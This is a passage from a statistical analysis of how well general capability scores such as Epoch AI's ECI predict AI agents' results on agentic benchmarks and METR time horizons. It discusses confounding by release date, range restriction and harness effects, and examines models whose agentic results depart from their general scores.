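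An invented example shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Suppose that log horizons correlate at 0.6 with each of seven exams and at 0.8 with each of three agentic benchmarks. Suppose also that the exams correlate with one another at 0.7, the agentic benchmarks with one another at 0.8, and each exam with each agentic benchmark at 0.6. An average of the seven exams would then explain 48% of the variance in log horizons, and an average of all ten tests 63%.

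The direction of the errors also suggests that the predictions depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a longer horizon than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted. But in the forum forecaster's regression, Anthropic's models tended to have slightly shorter horizons than predicted, while several of OpenAI's had longer ones. This may be because an index with more agentic benchmarks already reflects Claude models' strength as agents.

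Predicting horizons from a single exam avoids the circularity, and Ho and colleagues did this with GPQA Diamond. The exam involves no agentic work, yet it accounted for 75% of the variance in log horizons. This is the best evidence in their comparison that exams predict agentic performance. The fall from 0.85 with the index to 0.75 can't be attributed to circularity alone, because one exam is also a noisier measure of general capability than an index of 38 benchmarks.

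### The effect of release dates

A bigger problem is that newer models have both higher capability and longer horizons. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. METR's horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, so their natural logarithm has risen by about 2.08 a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a slope of 3.8, close to the formula's 3.69. The slope can therefore be estimated closely from the two trends alone, without matching any model's capability to its horizon.

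Release date also predicts the length of tasks GPT-6 Astra can finish nearly as well as capability does. Three doublings in the year after GPT-5 would turn its 137 minutes into about 18 hours. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that recent growth is closer to tenfold a year, which would give 23 hours. Both figures are lower than a working week, but the capability formula's range also starts below that, at 22 hours.

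How much capability adds to release date as a predictor of task horizon depends on how strongly capability and log horizon each correlate with release date. An R² of 0.85 between capability and log horizon corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. If both correlated at 0.9 with release date, the partial correlation between them would be (0.92 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.59, so among models of the same age, the more capable ones would tend to have clearly longer horizons. If both correlated at 0.95 with release date, the partial correlation would be only about 0.2.

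One way to test this would be to remove the effect of release date from both general capability and time horizon, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* did for benchmark scores, and correlate what remains. Three models released between April and August 2025 allow a small comparison. GPT-5 had a higher general capability than o3 and Grok 4, which were tied, and it had the longest horizon, but it was also the newest of the three.

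GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 make a cleaner comparison because they came out together. The extended index ranked one above the other and then reversed the order, so it gave no reliable information beyond their release date. This is weak evidence, however, because it comes from only two models and their time horizons are so uncertain.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's main suite consists mostly of software tasks. To see whether horizons are similar in other domains, METR's comparison across domains applied the method to nine other benchmarks with published scores. Many of these report only a model's overall score, so METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score given the task lengths. The results are much less precise than the main suite's.

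| Domain | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

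The first row includes exams as well as agentic tasks. Models could answer science questions and solve contest problems that take people about as long as the software tasks the models could complete as agents. This supports the view that the same capability underlies both. However, contest problems also get harder in ways other than length, so a model with similar time horizons on both kinds of task may not be equally skilled at them.

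Computer use lagged far behind, but this alone doesn't contradict a single general factor. A domain can be harder for all models, which the ECI's formula would represent as a higher difficulty. If computer-use horizons are 50 times shorter and double every four months, they are 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years, behind, which is close to METR's estimate of about two years. Part of the lag may have had little to do with reasoning or planning, since the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

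Different growth rates would be stronger evidence of separate abilities, because improvements in general capability would then not carry over equally. Growth has been slow in self-driving, but Tesla's driving software is a different kind of system from a language model, so this has little bearing on how the abilities of language models are related.

In some domains, a task's length has little to do with its difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That figure mostly reflects the questions, which usually depend on a few moments in the video, however long it is. METR suggests that time horizons are most meaningful when longer tasks contain more steps that must all go right.

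The relation between capability and horizons may also fail to carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the ECI with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. If the gap stayed constant, it would again reflect a difference in difficulty. However, Naam also finds that between June and October 2026 the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If that continues, general capability will be a poor guide to the length of real tasks that agents can finish, even if it still predicts results on METR's suite.

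Earlier evidence suggested the opposite. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but these ratings are too coarse to calculate a doubling time. Models were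 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

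## Whether the factor separates frontier models of similar strength

Someone choosing a model for agentic work usually compares a few strong models released within months of one another. The evidence that general capability predicts agentic performance comes mostly from samples in which some models are years older or far smaller than others. A factor can rank the models in such a sample almost perfectly and still poorly predict which of this year's best models is the better agent.

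### Range restriction

When the cases in a sample differ little on one variable, its correlations with other variables get weaker. Statisticians call this range restriction, and personnel psychologists routinely correct for it because they see job performance only for the people an employer hired. If r is the correlation in the full sample, and u is the standard deviation in the restricted sample divided by that in the full one, the correlation in the restricted sample is

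r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

To see why, suppose standardised exam and agentic scores correlate at r. The best linear prediction of a model's agentic score is then r times its exam score, with an error variance of 1 − r². If we keep only models whose exam scores have a standard deviation of u, the line and the error variance stay the same. The predicted agentic scores now have a standard deviation of ru, and the actual scores have a variance of r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing ru by the square root of that variance gives r', the correlation among these models.

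With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.27 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.073), or 0.513, so the correlation falls to 0.53.

| Correlation in full sample | Half the spread | 0.3 of the spread | 0.2 of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The link between exams and agentic work stays the same in these examples, so a weaker correlation among similar models does not by itself show that agentic work needs a separate ability. If agentic scores in the full sample have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.9 with exam scores, the typical prediction error is 8.7 points in both samples. Without the exams, predicting the average agentic score for every model would give a typical error of 20 points in the full sample but only 10.3 in the restricted one, so exam scores improve predictions much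 less in the restricted sample. If scores are roughly normal, the model with the better exam results is also the better agent in 86% of pairs in the full sample and 68% in the restricted one.

The formula assumes a linear relationship and equally large errors for weak and strong models. Both assumptions fail when scores get close to a benchmark's maximum. The formula also assumes that exam scores alone determined which models stayed in the restricted sample, which is rarely true for frontier models.

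Choosing models by an index that mixes exams with agentic benchmarks, as the ECI does, weakens the correlation much more. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.9 and someone keeps only models with similar averages of the two. If the spread of those averages shrinks to 0.3 times its original size, the correlation falls to 0.26 instead of 0.53. At 0.2 times, it becomes −0.14. Among models with exactly the same average, those better at exams must be worse as agents, so the two skills will seem to trade off even if they don't.

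### Release date and model size

Mixing old and new models strengthens correlations between benchmarks, as with METR's time horizons, which cover models going back to 2019. Epoch AI contrasts them with Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories that covers only models released since December 2024 and might therefore rank some models differently from other benchmarks. In its newsletter, Epoch AI partly attributes some of FrontierMath's high correlations to a wide range of model release dates.

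Release date can account for much of the correlation between two benchmarks. In the 19 models that David Krakauer analysed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores. If the two tests had nothing else in common, date alone would make their scores correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the scores still correlated at 0.47. These figures imply an original correlation of about 0.76, most of it due to date. Of the ten benchmark pairs, this one had the weakest correlation after the subtraction, and the average was 0.71.

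Model size can inflate correlations in the same way. Kearns studied open models with fewer than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. A curve based on size alone accounts for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the part of BIG-Bench Hard. When Kearns subtracted these curves, the average correlation between parts fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. In an ordinary factor analysis of the original scores, the largest of five factors explained 72% of the variance that the parts share. Size predicted 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

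Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size and that existing methods mistake size for capability. The figures support a weaker claim, because size leaves more than half of the variation in the factor unexplained, and the first component still explains 49% of the variance after the correction. Larger models may also be more capable, in which case a factor that rises with size can still measure capability.

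His remedy, the structured capabilities model, gives size an explicit place. It has two parts:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + other differences between models

score = loadings × capabilities + error specific to the test

The model estimates a separate w for each of its five capabilities. Kearns also transformed the scores with the formula log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], where B is the score and c is the score expected from guessing, so that differences near the ceiling count for more. On a test with two options per question, a score of 75% becomes 0 and a score of 95% becomes 2.2.

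The dominant factor disappears in the full model, where the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The full model both stretches the scores and controls for size, but the stretching made the difference. When Kearns fitted a version with stretched scores and no term for size, the three largest factors explained almost the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

The model's predictions are also only slightly better than those from the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use. Kearns hid one part of the benchmark at a time and predicted the scores of the language models that did best on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, and about 70% of it comes from a single part of the benchmark, which covers the order of events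 in time.

Separating size from capability is still a good idea, but companies rarely publish the parameter counts of frontier models. Analysts have to use release date instead, which is a rougher control because companies release small and large models at the same time.

### The general factor in successive periods

Comparing models from the same period removes most of the effect of release date. Krakauer did this with four exam-style benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), so his results show how well the general factor accounts for scores on these tests among models of the same period, but not whether it predicts agentic performance.

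| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 21% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 6% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 10% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 35% |

Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of the general factor. He argues that all skills improved together in 2023 because every company was training larger models on more text. Companies then began to specialise in long chains of reasoning, tools and code, and the skills stopped improving together.

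The last row has too few models to support that interpretation. Because four models can differ along at most three dimensions, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, and the second about 30%, even if scores on the four tests were completely unrelated. The observed shares are close to these, but they are also compatible with a strong general factor, because a correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% interval from about −0.90 to 0.99. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the second dimension suggestive.

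The two middle rows are more informative. In both periods, parallel analysis supports only one factor, so a general factor exists even among models released within six months or a year of one another. It is less clear whether the factor weakened, because each period has so few models. A single correlation of 0.90 from eight models is compatible with true values from 0.53 to 0.98, and a single correlation of 0.73 from seven models is compatible with true values from −0.05 to 0.96.

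Krakauer thinks the decline is real because a six-month period leaves little room for a time trend, but saturated benchmarks would produce the same decline. Suppose four tests measure exactly the same ability, and each score also contains noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. When models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tests correlate at 0.96 and the first component explains 97% of the variance. Near the ceiling, where true scores might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the tests correlate at 0.5 and the component explains 62.5%, even though the tests still measure a single ability. Average scores did rise between the two middle periods, from 59% to 80% on a set of benchmarks that also included GPQA Diamond.

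Agentic benchmarks can saturate too. In *Messier*, the best result from any model on each task averages 0.97 on function-calling benchmarks, where a model has to make correct tool calls, and 0.57 on business workflows. The function-calling benchmarks can hardly distinguish the best models any more, so a low correlation between them and exams would be weak evidence that the two measure different abilities.

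### Recent frontier models

PACE's rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified is 0.67 across 14 recent models, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.89. The interval is 0.45 to 0.93 for GAIA and 0.68 to 0.97 for the other two benchmarks. All four intervals should be wider, because many of the models are closely related. Narrowing the SWE-bench Verified interval to about 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 120 models, far more than the leading companies release in a year.

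The result for SWE-bench Verified also depends on resampling. Song and colleagues resampled the agentic tasks many times, recalculated every model's score, and fitted their formula to all the resampled scores to reduce overfitting to noise. Without this step, the correlation falls to 0.39, with an interval that includes zero. Noise matters a great deal because the models' scores are so close together. A 75% success rate on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points, nearly as large as PACE's average error of 2.1, although the models share some of that noise because they attempt the same tasks.

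*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores, mostly developer-reported, for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation was 0.72 across all 34 models and 0.65 in a core set of 23. Among the five best models on SWE-bench, SWE-bench scores differed by at most 1.3 points, while GPQA scores differed by up to 9.1.

For 13 models in Amin's table, all released between late September 2025 and February 2026, SWE-bench and GPQA scores correlate at 0.44. This is about what range restriction would produce. SWE-bench scores spread only 15% as widely among these models as in the full sample, and GPQA scores 58% as widely. Applied to the full-sample correlation of 0.72, the range restriction formula predicts 0.15 using the SWE-bench spread and 0.52 using the GPQA spread. Both predictions are inexact because the formula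 assumes the models were selected by score, and these were selected by release date.

With 13 models, leaving out just one can change the correlation greatly. It falls to 0.16 without Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model on both benchmarks, and rises to 0.65 without Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's GPQA score in the table, 74.1, may well be an error, since it is 17 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month.

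*AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its ranking of newer models correlates at 0.67 with MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, and at 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts. The paper concludes that general visual reasoning does not reliably predict agentic competence.

Noise could explain part of the disagreement, because the comparison used only 150 GPQA questions and 250 from each of the other two. A score of 85% on 150 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is enough to change the order of models of similar strength. *AgentVQA*'s spatial planning questions ranked 12 models in almost the same order as SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, with a correlation of 0.90. This is better evidence for something specific to agentic work, but both also test spatial skill, so the match may not come from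 a broad agentic ability.

Some samples are too small to be useful. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on research into the inner workings of neural networks. For four frontier models, its overall ranking correlates at 0.80 with Artificial Analysis's general index, and the paper takes this as a sign that the two align. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders give a correlation of 0.80 or more, so a benchmark that ranked the models at random would do as well one time in six.

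### One harness and complete scores

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) avoided several of these problems by using Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The company tests every model itself in one harness, and 96 model versions had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so Zhu did not have to estimate missing scores. Four benchmarks formed an "economic" group: GDPval, which tests professional work; Terminal-Bench; and two tests of customer service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

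Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor analysis fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall (−5.3 to 32.7 points) includes zero. When the analysis included only one version of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

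After the subtraction, parallel analysis still supported exactly one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. A harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82. These loadings suggest an agentic factor, but AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than either customer service test. The factor may partly reflect how careful a model is, or how recent and well trained it is in ways that a straight-line date trend misses.

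Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement is small but larger than chance would explain with the linear methods, which predicted best, and it disappears with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the extra structure is not specific to agentic work.

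These results allow a rough estimate of how well the general score predicts economic benchmark performance among models of similar age and scale. Release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, while the average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77%. That average must therefore explain at least 31 of the remaining 54 points, or 58%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76. If the strongest of these models spread half as widely, range restriction would lower the correlation to about 0.5, and the model with the better general score would be the better agent in about two pairs out of three.

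Even this estimate probably overstates the general factor's predictive power. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the average still included the other three and the harder version of Terminal-Bench. Zhu did not exclude the whole group at once, so the analysis does not show how well exams alone would predict economic benchmarks. The sample also mixes models of different strength, including both Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

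### An analysis that would settle the matter

A decisive study would start with a complete table of scores for models released within about three months of one another. One organisation would run every model in the same harness, with the same time and cost limits, and would include only one version of each model. Reasoning effort would also need to be comparable. In Amin's data, giving GPT-5.4 more computation moved it 7.8 points relative to the trend between coding and science scores.

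The table would need at least four or five agentic benchmarks from different fields, all hard enough that the best models score well below the maximum. Researchers would build the general factor from exams alone. They would run every benchmark several times to measure the noise, and adjust for model size and for release date within the three months. Where developers keep parameter counts secret, the price of running a model could serve as a crude substitute for size.

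A three-month period might include only 15 suitable models. A correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.81. Researchers could add models without mixing old and new ones by repeating the study in later periods and averaging the correlations found within each period. Six periods with 15 different models each would narrow the interval to between 0.31 and 0.65.

The most important result would be the pattern of residuals, the differences between models' agentic scores and the scores predicted from general capability. If general capability alone explains agentic performance, residuals should not correlate across fields such as software repair and customer service. Range restriction and noise should also fully account for any weaker correlation between general capability and agentic scores among models released around the same time. If residuals do correlate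 across fields, and persist when researchers rerun the benchmarks, agentic ability is partly separate from general capability even among the best models. Adding a coding exam to the predictors would then show whether programming skill explains what the different kinds of agentic work have in common.

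## Models whose agentic results depart from their general scores

A model may do much better or worse on an agentic benchmark than its general score predicts. The gap can reflect a real strength or weakness as an agent, or it can come from luck, an unsuitable harness or a faulty test. If the strength or weakness is real, the gap should be larger than the benchmark's margin of error and recur on other agentic benchmarks and in other harnesses.

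### Working out a residual

Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, released in May 2026, is one of nine models that Shi and colleagues ran on 82 hard agentic tasks. Its results look poor for a model of its general capability.

Epoch AI gives an ECI value for eight of the nine models. If we leave out Qwen3.7 Max and fit the ECI's S-shaped curve to the other seven models' results in the Terminus-2 harness, we get

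log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.255 + 0.138 × (ECI − 153),

where p is the expected share of tasks solved. Qwen3.7 Max has an ECI of 153.55, so the right-hand side is −2.179 and p is 10.2%, or about eight tasks. The model solved four tasks, or 4.9%, so its residual is −5.3 points.

| Model | ECI | Predicted | Actual | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 18.7% | 19.5% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.8% | 15.9% | −0.9 |
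| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 11.6% | 11.0% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 153.6 | 10.2% | 4.9% | −5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 7.4% | 8.5% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 5.9% | 3.7% | −2.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 147.8 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 1.3 |

The other seven residuals are small partly because the curve was fitted to those models. Even so, the general score predicted their agentic results well, and Qwen3.7 Max departs noticeably from the curve.

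Each model attempted each of the 82 tasks once, so a model with a true success rate of 10.2% has a standard error of √(0.102 × 0.898 / 82), or 3.3 points. The residual is 1.6 standard errors. A model with that true rate would solve four tasks or fewer about 7% of the time. With eight models, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one would fall that far short by luck. Uncertainty in the ECI matters less, because the curve still predicts 8.3% at the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen3.7 Max.

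Qwen3.7 Max also solved only four of the 82 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, where the same method predicts 10.9%. Terminus-2 is therefore unlikely to have caused the shortfall, but both runs used the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks would have affected both.

The way Shi and colleagues chose the tasks makes Qwen3.7 Max's shortfall a little more convincing. They kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed, which should have handicapped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini still solved nine tasks in Terminus-2, while Qwen3.7 Max, whose ECI is only one point lower, solved four. Qwen3.7 Max may well be a weaker agent than its general score suggests, but a shortfall of this size would need about 300 tasks to reach three standard errors.

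### Claude and Gemini

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than Ho and colleagues predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

The reversal rules out the explanation that the index merely underrated Claude models, because they would then have done better than predicted on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues see the reversal as weak evidence that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, concentrates on multimodal tasks, which combine text with images or other media.

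Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to measure such departures across several benchmarks. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, but estimates a model's capability only from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. To estimate the error, Epoch AI repeats the calculation about 10,000 times on random draws from the model's results in that field. A model whose lead depends on one benchmark therefore has a wide error interval.

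Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses this method and reports that Claude models in most generations, including recent ones, have been better at software engineering than their general scores imply. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern for one developer. Claude models have also been worse at mathematics than their general scores imply, but this gap may be closing, since the mathematics ECI for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within one point of the general ECI. The method probably understates both gaps slightly, because the general ECI includes the software and mathematics benchmarks too.

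Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest recent example of a model that did better on exams than on agentic tasks. When it came out in February 2026, it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index and scored 77.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than double its predecessor's score. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it got only 40% on GDPval-AA, an agentic test of professional work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 57% and Z.ai's GLM-5 got 45%, although their ECI values were 2.4 and 8.4 points lower than Gemini's.

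Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as its ECI predicted on the 82 hard tasks, so this weakness did not extend to all agentic work. Google also seems to have dealt with the weakness since. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the new version of its index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in that version. Five are agentic, so a model that is weak at agentic work is unlikely to lead it.

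### Pairs with similar general scores

Comparing two models with nearly the same general score avoids fitting a curve. Each pair below consists of models released in 2026 whose 90% intervals for the ECI overlap.

| Models and release dates | ECI | Agentic test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (11 February) and Kimi K2.5 (27 January) | 146.2 and 148.2 | Vending-Bench 2 | $4,432 and $1,198 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) and GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 157.7 and 158.7 | GDPval-AA v2 | 1638 and 1531 (Elo) |
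| Grok 4.5 (8 July) and Muse Spark 1.1 (9 July) | 153.9 and 154.3 | Coding Agent Index | 76 and 69 |
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July) and GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) | 161.6 and 161.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 49.0% and 39.9% |

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are Chinese open-weight models. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that people comparing the two models' code rated them almost equally, at 1449 and 1447 Elo. Yet GLM-5 ended a simulated year of running a business with 3.7 times as much money as Kimi K2.5. It also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at professional work, so it did better than expected from its ECI on two very different agentic tests.

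Other GLM models show the same pattern. GLM-4.5 did well on several agentic benchmarks, although its base model scored low in mathematics. In September 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out business workflows across simulated applications. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models at the time. GLM-5.2's result on the 82 hard tasks does not fit the pattern, because it was only 1.4 points above the curve. Among Chinese open-weight models, the evidence of a real departure is still strongest for GLM.

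The size of that departure depends on the general score used. *GLM-5 Scales Up* notes that GLM-5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, but its ECI is 7 to 9 points below theirs. The Artificial Analysis index may already reflect GLM-5's strength as an agent, since agentic tests made up half of the index's weight in June 2026.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lead on a different agentic test, so these results don't establish which is the better agent overall. Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 107 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, which on the usual Elo scale means its work would be preferred in about 65% of comparisons. But GPT-5.5 solved more of the 82 hard tasks, both in Terminus-2 and when each model used its own developer's harness.

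In the July 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, xAI's Grok 4.5 ran in the Grok Build harness and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ran in Opencode, so the seven-point gap between them may come from the harnesses rather than the models. There is better evidence that Grok 4.6's agentic results depart from its general scores. It scored 66.7% on AutomationBench-AA, nearly seven points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its ECI is 4.9 points lower. With 657 tasks, the difference in benchmark scores is about 2.5 standard errors.

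The nine-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is suggestive at best, because the benchmark has only 66 tasks and the gap amounts to about six of them. Artificial Analysis ran every task three times, which reduces the noise from individual attempts but not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

The largest well-measured agentic gap is between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied at 53 on the general index in September 2026. Artificial Analysis found that Astra completed 41.6% of the AutomationBench-AA workflows without breaking a rule, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1. That difference is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 59.1% to 52.0%. But Fable 5.1 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, which has agents work on projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. The two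 models seem to be good at different kinds of agentic work.

Astra's advantage also extends beyond agentic work. On GDP.pdf, a single-response test of reasoning about professional documents, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 33.2% for Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1. Five days later, the company reported 31% for Astra, so even results from the same tester can vary by a couple of points.

Scores from different versions of an index can differ far more. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the general index in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and 51 in September, after Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Raschka, who splits the index into profiles of models' strengths, records the date of the data for this reason.

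### Coding and mathematics specialists

Early coding models had low general scores. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B came out on the same day in November 2023 and are about the same size, but the coding model has an ECI of 96 and the general one has 117. If a coding model's agentic score looked high for an ECI of 96, the reason might only have been that the ECI didn't measure most of what the model could do.

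Newer coding models are much closer to general ones. Kimi K2.7 Code, from June 2026, has an ECI of 150.5, compared with 151.0 for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.3-Codex has an ECI of 156.2 and GPT-5.4 has 156.5, and the two earned similar amounts in the vending machine simulation. Specialising in code therefore does not always produce a large departure in either direction. The most likely reason is that developers now add coding practice to models that are already strong in general, but they publish too little about training to confirm this.

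There is less evidence about mathematics specialists. Kuang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-72B was the worst of the seven models they compared at carrying out single operations, but they did not test it as an agent. GPT-6 Astra is a general model with exceptional mathematics scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It scored 68% on DeepSWE, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 72%, but beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Strength in mathematics evidently doesn't carry over equally to all agentic work, even within programming.

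### What could explain the departures

Differences in training priorities are the most natural explanation for Claude's lead in software engineering and for the GLM models' agentic results. Experiments on other models show that training could have such effects, since practice at office tasks alone raised one model's success at software repair. For the commercial models, this explanation remains conjecture because outside researchers cannot, for example, compare Claude with a version that had less coding practice.

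**Harness.** Researchers have tested differences in harness most directly as an explanation. Changing the harness rarely changes the ranking of models, but it can greatly change the gaps between their scores. On the 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex led Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code by 21.9 points. When both ran in Terminus-2, the lead was 11.0 points. The three strongest models did best in their own developers' harnesses, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 did better in Terminus-2 than in Claude Code. A comparison can therefore double a gap if it runs some models in a harness built for them and others in a harness built for another developer's models.

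Two models with the same general score may use very different amounts of computation. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task on the general index, while Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. On the professional tasks in GDPval-AA v2, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, and scored about 45 Elo points below Sol. Stopping too soon could explain the lower score, but in the Coding Agent Index Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol and still scored seven points higher. Nobody has reported testing this explanation by making Astra take more turns on GDPval-AA v2.

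Another example is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has almost the same ECI as Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.4 and 154.6). But *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Flash cost more to run on the general index, even though it is the cheaper kind of model in Google's range. The two models might score very differently on an agentic benchmark with a tight cost limit.

**Selective reporting.** A developer that publishes only its best results can raise a model's general score, which will make the model's results on other people's agentic tests look disappointing. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and counters it by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of tests matters. OpenAI highlighted scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and called the model state of the art in professional work. Artificial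 Analysis found that the model had improved by about 90 Elo points on one test of professional work but got worse on another.

**Contamination.** If a model has seen benchmark questions or close copies of them in training, its general score will be too high and it will seem to underperform as an agent. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. This evidence may not apply to Qwen3.7 Max, which is not open-weight, and no test has shown that contamination inflated its scores. Contamination is also unlikely to explain GLM-5.3's strong result on AutomationBench-AA, because Artificial Analysis used tasks that are not public.

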